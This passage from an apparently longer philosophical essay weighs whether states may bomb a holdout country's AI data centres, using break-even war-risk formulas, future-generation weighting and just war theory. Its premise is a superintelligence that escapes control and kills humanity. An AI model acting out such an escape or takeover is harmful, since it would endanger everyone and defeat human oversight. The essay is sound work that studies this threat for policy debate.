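Extinction would also prevent future people from being born. Bostrom meant to analyse timing from that point of view too, but he says in the introduction to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he set that analysis aside and might never finish it. In contrast to the new paper, his 2003 work showed that even very long delays could be worthwhile for the sake of future people if they made extinction less likely.

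People who count future lives can accept a much higher risk of nuclear war, because any survivors could still have descendants. About 130 million babies are born each year. At that rate, 130 trillion more people would be born over a million years, roughly as long as a typical mammal species lasts. In the first case, where a strike cuts the chance of extinction by five percentage points, counting only about 700 years of future births would justify the strike even if nuclear war were certain.

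This assumes that a war would have no lasting effect on births, which is too optimistic if it killed 5 billion people. It also assumes that humanity would eventually recover. Let F be the number of future people, and c the chance that a nuclear war would cause extinction or end civilisation for good. If permanent collapse would cost about as many future lives as extinction, the formula becomes

break-even war risk = p × s × (N + F) ÷ (W + c × F)

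When F is enormous, N and W hardly matter, and the break-even risk is close to p × s ÷ c. Toby Ord's estimate implies that c is about 0.3 percent if the chance of a war this century is one in three. At that value, a five-point cut in the risk of extinction would justify even a certain war. For the same cut, the break-even risk falls to 50 percent if c is 10 percent, and to 10 percent if c is 50 percent, which is little more than when only living people were counted. If c is above about 61 percent, counting future generations makes a strike harder to justify, because the war would then destroy a larger share of the future population than of the present one.

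If a strike delayed dangerous AI by five years, the delay would give existing people a few more years of life even if someone then built the same AI. It would benefit future generations only if people used the time to make AI safer or to agree on a lasting ban.

The comparison depends heavily on how much weight a government should give to people who don't exist yet. If it gave each year's births 3 percent less weight than the previous year's, as economists often do with future money, all future births would count as about 4.3 billion people. The threshold in the first case would then rise only from 8 to about 12.5 percent. Many philosophers reject this kind of discounting because it would make one death today worse than a million deaths 500 years from now.

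Real governments give future people some weight, but less than people alive now. In the argument over *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic of Bostrom cited plans to store nuclear waste safely for hundreds of years as evidence that governments care about future people. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on people alive now and leave large debts to later generations. The critic also pointed out that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any.

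### Tiny chances of enormous losses

If the calculation counts trillions of future lives, almost any change in the chance of extinction can outweigh everything else. If there could be 130 trillion future people, a strike that reduced the chance of extinction by one in a million would save 130 million lives on average. That would justify a 2.6 percent risk of killing 5 billion people, if we ignore the chance that a war would end civilisation. But nobody could tell whether a strike had reduced the chance of extinction by that amount or had raised it just as much by driving the project into hiding.

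In 2007 Yudkowsky named this kind of problem Pascal's mugging. In Bostrom's version, an unarmed stranger asks a man for his wallet and promises an enormous reward in return. The man is almost certain that the stranger is lying. But if he considers only the expected payoff, a large enough promise makes it rational to hand over the wallet. Most people think that he should refuse, and that a government should likewise refuse to start a war over a tiny chance of saving trillions of people.

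Supporters of counting small chances can reply that ignoring them is dangerous too. A government that ignored a thousand 1 in 10,000 risks of disaster would face a total risk of about 10 percent. Supporters can also count the small chance that a nuclear war would end civilisation for good. If that chance were 0.3 percent, a 2.6 percent risk of war would add a 78 in a million chance of losing the whole future. That is 78 times the risk the strike removes, so in this example even people who count every tiny chance should oppose the strike.

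The objection is weak against someone who thinks AI has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, which is higher than the risk of dying in many kinds of dangerous operation. It is stronger against a particular strike. Even if the danger from AI is large, one raid could have a very small chance of deciding whether humanity survives if the holdout can rebuild or several other countries are only months behind.

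## Whether it is right to risk war even if it saves more lives

A government could be wrong to bomb a holdout's data centre even if it has worked out that doing so would save lives on average. Similarly, most people think a surgeon may not kill a healthy patient and use the organs to save five dying ones.

Just war theory is the part of moral philosophy that covers when and how states may fight. Almost none of it concerns AI. The philosophers below wrote mainly about nuclear deterrence, terrorism and the invasion of Iraq, so applying their arguments to data centres extends them to a case they did not discuss. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* does deal with AI, but it examines what would tempt governments to attack, not whether they may.

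### The conditions for a just war

To be justified, a war traditionally needs a just cause, a legitimate authority, a reasonable chance of success and the right intention. It must also be a last resort and do less harm than it prevents. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *War*, Seth Lazar treats only these last two conditions as strictly necessary. He thinks the others matter because they affect the balance of good and harm.

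Just cause is the hardest condition of a just war for a strike on a data centre to meet. Traditional theorists accept only defence against aggression and intervention to stop atrocities, and a country that is training an AI has committed neither aggression nor atrocities. The closest justification is defence against a future attack. In *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan writes that many people would approve of this when there is compelling evidence that a state will attack unjustly, defence will be impossible or much harder later, and peaceful means have failed. Superintelligence would meet the second condition better than almost any weapon, since on MIRI's account nobody could stop it once it escaped. It doesn't meet the first, because the country refusing the ban may not be planning to attack anyone.

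Lango, another just war theorist, argues that a state that has or is seeking weapons of mass destruction can pose enough of a threat to give others just cause to disarm it. Someone who counted an uncontrollable AI as such a weapon could extend his argument to data centres. But the members of a moratorium fear an AI that would kill regardless of what its owner decided, unlike an ordinary weapon, which kills when its owner decides to use it.

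A government can meet the last-resort condition without trying everything else first. Lazar explains that if a milder option is less likely to work, the government has to weigh that disadvantage against the harm the option avoids. Suppose, as an invented example, that an AI has a 10 percent chance of killing all 8.2 billion people. Bombing would halve that danger but add a 7 percent risk of a nuclear war that killed 5 billion, saving a net 60 million lives on average. Sabotage would remove only 30 percent of the danger but add just a 1 percent risk of the same war, saving a net 196 million on average. Bombing is better than doing nothing here, but it isn't a last resort, because sabotage is better still.

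Like the sums of expected deaths, proportionality compares an attack with doing nothing. But most just war theorists don't weigh all deaths equally. They usually think it worse to kill people than to fail to save them, and worse to kill on purpose than as a side effect. In the example above, bombing breaks even at a war risk of about 8 percent if all deaths count equally. If each death that the attack caused counted twice, the limit would fall to about 4 percent, and the attack would fail the test. The attackers could answer that those deaths should count for less because the holdout's leaders would have fired the missiles, though the attackers would have known when they attacked that this might happen.

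A poor chance of success does not necessarily rule out a war if every alternative is worse. But it makes the killing harder to justify, because the deaths are more likely to bring no benefit to weigh against them.

On legitimate authority, Lazar argues that a government that goes to war without its people's authorisation commits an extra wrong, because it uses their resources and exposes them to danger. A parliament could authorise a strike for its own citizens but not for Kenyans or Brazilians, who might starve after a large nuclear war. The UN Security Council comes closest to representing them, but MIRI's draft treaty lets any one country that joins it decide to attack.

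### The case against preventive war

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the best-known modern book on the subject, Michael Walzer objected to preventive war partly because its victims have not yet done anything wrong. A country that attacks over a future danger, he wrote, makes war on soldiers engaged in "entirely legitimate (non-threatening) activities". He also doubted that anyone could do the calculations such a war requires, and feared that governments that tried would come to see war as an ordinary part of politics.

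In *Preventive War* (2004), the law professor David Luban argues that the likely consequences are enough to condemn a general right to preventive war. Such a right would permit many more wars. Governments would start them based on guesses about the future, which reasonable people disagree about and frightened people judge badly. It would also make rivals legitimate targets for each other, because each side's right to attack first would make it a threat to the other. Even Henry Kissinger warned in 2002 against making prevention a principle that every country could use. Luban adds that governments might lie about the danger, but he puts less weight on this because his other objections apply even to honest governments.

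All of this applies to AI, where honest experts disagree widely about the danger. Luban also points out that once a preventive war has begun, nobody can find out whether the fear behind it was justified. If the members destroyed a data centre, they would never learn what the AI inside would have done. Supporters and critics could argue over whether the raid had succeeded or had killed many people for nothing, and no evidence would settle the dispute.

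Shue (2005), in *Preemption, Prevention and Predation*, argues that when countries generally don't strike first, each is safer waiting, which makes its rivals safer waiting too. Once first strikes become acceptable, that safety is gone, and rivals fall into the mutual fear that Arnold described. Shue makes an exception for terrorists who will try to kill as many people as they can no matter what anyone does, because threatening them can't make them more dangerous.

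A hostile superintelligence might resemble Shue's terrorists, since threats wouldn't change its goals. But the bombs would fall on a country whose government would respond, perhaps by moving its next data centre underground, putting its missiles on alert or bombing the attackers' own data centres. Shue's exception therefore applies better to destroying an escaped AI than to attacking a state that is building one.

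### Arguments for narrow exceptions

Luban would allow preventive force against a rogue state that poses a grave threat. His model of such a state is Nazi Germany, whose leader had glorified violence from the start of his career and acted accordingly. Luban would let only the threatened country attack, but superintelligence would threaten every country, so this limit would exclude almost none of them.

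Luban's more important limit excludes dangers whose seriousness isn't connected with the target's intentional acts, because otherwise his exception would permit too many wars. A holdout builds its data centre on purpose but doesn't intend the AI to escape. If building it is enough, the exception might cover an attack. If the holdout must intend harm, the exception covers only an attack on a government that wants AI for conquest. Luban's reason for making the exception favours the second reading, since Hitler's record helped people predict what he would do, but a government's record is little help in predicting what its AI would do.

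McMahan argues that one person may sometimes kill another to prevent a future attack. In one of his cases, an illness will completely paralyse you for a time, starting in about a week, and an old enemy plans to kill you then. You have read the plan in his diary, but he has convinced the police that you are deluded, and only one hospital can keep you alive. McMahan thinks you may kill him first. An attack planned for next week can be more certain than one already under way, since an attacker may turn out to be incompetent or change his mind. On this view, when preventive killing is wrong, the reason is usually weak evidence. Dipert similarly argues that some preventive wars are moral, and that most intuitions against them come from doubts about what we can know.

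McMahan imagines an "intentionometer" that would reveal other people's intentions without error, and says it would transform the ethics of preventive defence. He thinks that without one, the evidence is almost never strong enough to justify such defence, especially against states, where many leaders with different aims have to agree before the state acts. An intentionometer wouldn't settle the case of a data centre, because its engineers might intend only good and still build a deadly AI. The members would need a test that reliably showed what an AI would do once it was powerful, and nobody has one.

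His real example of a justified preventive attack is Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor. He writes that it caused no casualties, but it killed eleven people. His argument also relies on Iraq's hostility to Israel. Iraq had never signed an armistice, and an official newspaper had said the reactor was meant for use against "the Zionist enemy". A holdout that wanted AI to design medicines would give its attackers no such reason.

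### Whether AI developers are legitimate targets

Philosophers call a person liable to attack if attacking them would not wrong them. In McMahan's view, people become liable by being morally responsible for an unjust threat, not merely by being dangerous. He imagines a five-year-old whose genes make it more than 99 percent certain that he will become a serial killer. It might be permissible to keep the boy away from other people for life, but it would wrong him, because he has done nothing. Society would owe him as happy a life as it could give him.

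Unlike the boy, AI developers have chosen to do something risky, but unlike the enemy with the diary, they don't mean to kill anyone. They are more like a driver in an example from McMahan's other work. The driver is careful and the car is well maintained, but he loses control through bad luck and is about to hit a pedestrian. McMahan thinks the pedestrian may kill the driver if nothing else will work, because the driver chose an activity that everyone knows can kill. The driver isn't to blame, but he is more responsible than the pedestrian for the fact that one of them has to die. By the same reasoning, engineers who carried on after hearing serious warnings of human extinction could be liable even if they sincerely thought their AI was safe.

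If that is right, though, many other people are liable too. The electricians who wired the building contributed to the danger, as did the investors, the customers and perhaps the taxpayers. Lazar raises this problem for war in general and calls it the "responsibility dilemma". A low standard of responsibility makes many ordinary civilians legitimate targets, while a standard high enough to protect them also protects so many soldiers that almost no war could be just. For AI, a high standard might make only the executives and officials who ordered the project liable, and they probably wouldn't be in the data centre when it was bombed. The people inside would mostly be technicians and guards.

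A country would be easier to condemn for building the AI if it had promised not to. McMahan argues that an earlier offence can make a state liable to preventive attack if the offence also increases the danger. If Iraq had still had weapons of mass destruction in 2003, for instance, it would have broken the 1991 ceasefire. A country that cheated on a moratorium it had signed would be in a similar position, but one that had never signed would not.

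A strike on a data centre has one moral advantage over most preventive wars. McMahan worries mainly that such wars require attackers to kill soldiers who have done nothing yet. The target here is a machine, so the members could bomb at night and warn the staff to leave first, and any deaths would be side effects. If they killed a guard who wasn't liable, they would owe the family compensation, as society would owe the boy a good life.

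### People who took no part

If the strike led to a large nuclear war, a farmer in Kenya might starve, though no account of liability applies to her. She hasn't built an AI, voted for a government that did, or joined a treaty against one.

Some philosophers think it is permissible to impose a risk on people if it improves everyone's prospects, even if some of them end up dead. A vaccine that saves many children and kills a few can be acceptable because every child had a better chance with it than without it. This test is stricter than adding up expected deaths, because it has to hold for each person. For a given person, a strike improves the odds of survival only if

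p × s > e × w

where p, s and e are, as before, the danger from the AI, the share of it that a strike removes and the added risk of nuclear war, and w is that person's own chance of dying in the war.

In the earlier example, p is 10 percent, s is 50 percent and e is 7 percent, so the strike lowers everyone's risk from AI by 5 percentage points. Someone on a farm in New Zealand might have a 20 percent chance of dying if war broke out, which adds 1.4 points to her risk, so the strike makes her safer. Someone in a targeted city might have a 90 percent chance, which adds 6.3 points, so the strike puts her in more danger. The strike saves lives overall but fails this test. It would pass only if the risk of war were below about 5.6 percent.

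The answer also depends on whose estimate of p the members use. If the Kenyan farmer's government puts the danger from AI at 1 percent, the strike lowers her risk from AI by only half a percentage point. By that estimate, a 7 percent risk of war makes even the New Zealander less safe. The members would be telling billions of people that the strike was in their interest, based on an estimate that many of those people reject.

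Other philosophers think that whether people consent to a risk matters more than whether it improves their prospects. On this view, it is wrong to gamble with a person's life without her consent, even for her own good. Applied strictly, this would rule out many ordinary activities, such as flying aeroplanes, which sometimes crash into the houses of people who never agreed to the risk. Defenders of consent usually allow small risks that people impose on each other for shared benefits. A 7 percent chance of nuclear war is not small, and it isn't an everyday risk of this kind.

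However, the Kenyan farmer never agreed to the AI project either. If the danger is real, the holdout is gambling with her life, and leaving the data centre alone lets it continue. So the lack of consent counts against both choices. Critics of a strike can still say that creating a danger is worse than failing to stop one that someone else created. That distinction matters to many people, but it is less helpful to a government that sold the holdout its chips or ran similar projects until recently.

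*Unsatisfying Wars* (Blum and Luban, 2014), which discusses the American war on terror, argues that no country has a right to reduce its own risk to zero by shifting danger onto outsiders. Once its risk is low enough to bear, it must stop fighting. A strike on AI would shift danger onto outsiders but would also protect them. Blum and Luban add that people who demand far more protection from foreign enemies than from disease or crime are probably judging the danger irrationally. A government that let its own companies run a 5 percent risk of extinction would probably be making this mistake if it bombed another country for doing the same.

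### Supreme emergencies

Many people who think killing the innocent is wrong would make an exception to prevent a large enough catastrophe. Philosophers call this view threshold deontology. It prohibits killing the innocent even to save more lives, unless the harm prevented would exceed some threshold, beyond which the right choice depends on how many lives it saves.

Walzer's version is the "supreme emergency", a danger that is both imminent and horrifying. He argued, with some hesitation, that Britain could deliberately kill civilians by bombing German cities in 1940, because a Nazi victory seemed close and would have been an exceptional kind of disaster. He thought that leaders who acted on such an emergency would still be guilty of a wrong, and that they must not cause something even worse.

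Extinction would clearly be horrifying enough. Whether it was imminent would depend on how close the AI was to completion, and a half-built data centre would probably not be an imminent threat. To meet Walzer's last condition, the members would also have to be confident that their attack wouldn't lead to a war that ended civilisation.

A threshold is also hard to apply to a disaster that may never happen. Suppose the prohibition no longer applies when breaking it would prevent at least a billion deaths. An AI with a 10 percent chance of killing everyone would cause 820 million deaths on average, which is below the threshold. If only the size of the possible disaster matters, that AI meets the threshold, but so does one with a one in a million chance of killing everyone. Critics of threshold deontology complain that any line is arbitrary, since nobody can explain why a billion deaths should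 change the rules when 999 million don't. Uncertainty adds a second arbitrary line, for how likely the disaster has to be.

Someone also has to declare the supreme emergency, and *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"* raises the question of whether one's enemies could use the idea too. In a dispute over AI they very likely could, because Walzer applied it to threats against a single political community, including the end of its way of life. Chinese leaders who expected an American superintelligence to dominate their country for ever could claim a supreme emergency and bomb American data centres, even if they thought the AI was perfectly controllable.

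Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane proposed a partial remedy in 2004. A state that wanted to use preventive force would have to present its evidence to others first and accept an impartial inquiry afterwards, with penalties if its case proved false. This would discourage lying, but it would do less to prevent honest mistakes about AI, because the inquiry might never find out whether the AI had been dangerous.

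### Parfit's comparison

The British philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known reason for treating extinction as a special kind of disaster. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he expected most people to disagree. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth could remain habitable for another billion years, so the surviving 1 percent could be the ancestors of nearly everyone who will ever live. People who care less about the number of future lives might still regret the loss of all future science, art and moral progress.

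Today the last 1 percent would be about 82 million people. Parfit's comparison supports Yudkowsky's view that nuclear war is the lesser danger as long as enough people survive to rebuild. It also explains how Yudkowsky could consider such losses without being indifferent to the people who would die.

One reply is that people who never exist can't be harmed by not existing. On that view, the second war is worse mainly because it kills another 82 million people, which is dreadful but much less than the 8.1 billion killed in either war. Samuel Scheffler, an American philosopher, takes a middle position. He argues that much of what living people do, from cancer research to teaching, would lose its point if humanity were about to end. If so, extinction would be especially bad for people alive today, even without counting trillions of future lives.

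Parfit compared outcomes, which doesn't settle what anyone may do to bring them about. Someone can agree that extinction would be far worse than any other disaster and still think it wrong to risk killing billions of innocent people to make extinction slightly less likely. His comparison also assumes that the survivors would recover.

### Threatening what it would be wrong to do

A threat of war can save lives on average even if carrying it out would lead to more deaths. In that case, it seems right to make the threat but wrong to carry it out. The ban's members could bluff if the holdout would believe them, but if spies or leaks would expose the bluff, they would have to really intend to carry out the threat.

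The American philosopher Gregory Kavka studied this problem during the Cold War. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), he imagined a country that can prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate. If deterrence failed, retaliation would kill millions of innocent people and might destroy the human race, so it would plainly be wrong. Most moralists accept that it is also wrong to intend to do something you know is wrong. For example, someone who resolves to kill a neighbour at the next insult is a bad person even if the insult never comes.

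Kavka thought that this principle fails for deterrence. An intention normally matters because it leads to the act, but a deterrent intention affects other people's behaviour directly, and if it works, the occasion for the act never arises. The country forms the intention because having it will keep the peace, not because it wants to retaliate. Kavka concluded that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to fulfil. McMahan, in *Deterrence and Deontology*, also rejects the argument that nuclear deterrence is immoral because of the intention behind it, though he thinks other arguments against deterrence are strong.

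Kavka's reasoning gives only limited support to threatening a holdout. He assumed that the threat would very likely work, so the country making it ran only a small risk of having to do something evil. A threat that fails one time in five carries a large risk of this. The retaliation he considered would also come too late to protect anyone, whereas an airstrike might still stop the AI. His paradox arises for people who think the danger from AI is moderate and who prefer the threat to the bombing. It doesn't arise for Yudkowsky, because he thinks the strike itself would be right.

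Those people face a second problem that Kavka described. A rational and decent leader can't sincerely intend to do something while seeing conclusive reasons against it. Kavka argued that such a leader might have reason to corrupt his own character so that he could mean the threat. A government could get a similar result by handing the decision to a commander who had no doubts, or to an automatic system. Either would make the threat more believable and a needless war more likely. MIRI's treaty does neither, since each member remains free to decide against attacking, and a holdout could count on members to decide that way.

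Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between making such a threat and carrying it out. His standard is more demanding than Kavka's, and it means that anyone who threatens a strike should also be able to justify launching it.

### Whether a rival could use the same principle

McMahan tests the American case for invading Iraq in 2003 by asking whether the same reasoning would justify an attack on the United States. The Bush administration said that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, a recent history of aggression and a habit of making threats. Critics pointed out that all three were true of the United States, yet no American official would have accepted that Iraq had a right to attack it. The administration could answer that only unjust threats count, but most people in most countries believe that their own threats are just.

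An American who wants to bomb a rogue Chinese data centre should consider whether the same reasoning would let China bomb one in Texas. The principle that "the United States may stop China from getting superintelligence first" permits only the American strike, so it is only a statement of national interest. A principle that a country may attack whenever it sincerely fears a rival's AI applies to both countries, but it would let them bomb each other now.

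Yudkowsky's rule does better, because it binds every country equally. Supporters in the United States have to accept that the rule would let members bomb American data centres if the country refused to join, and that it might respond with nuclear weapons. MAIM also applies to both sides.

Passing the test doesn't make a principle right. A fanatic might accept being bombed under his own rule. The test also becomes much harder if the two sides disagree about the facts. Suppose China sincerely believes that a project in Texas will kill everyone, and American scientists have good evidence that it won't. Most Americans would say that China may not attack, because it is wrong about the danger. But then the principle permits an attack only by a country that is right, and every country that wants to attack will think it is. Luban would judge a rule by what would happen if most states followed it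 most of the time. A rule that let each government decide when a rival's AI was deadly would permit far more attacks than there were deadly AIs. The members of a moratorium could reduce the number of attacks by letting a body that included the accused country's allies judge the evidence, though that body might decide too late to stop an AI that really was deadly.
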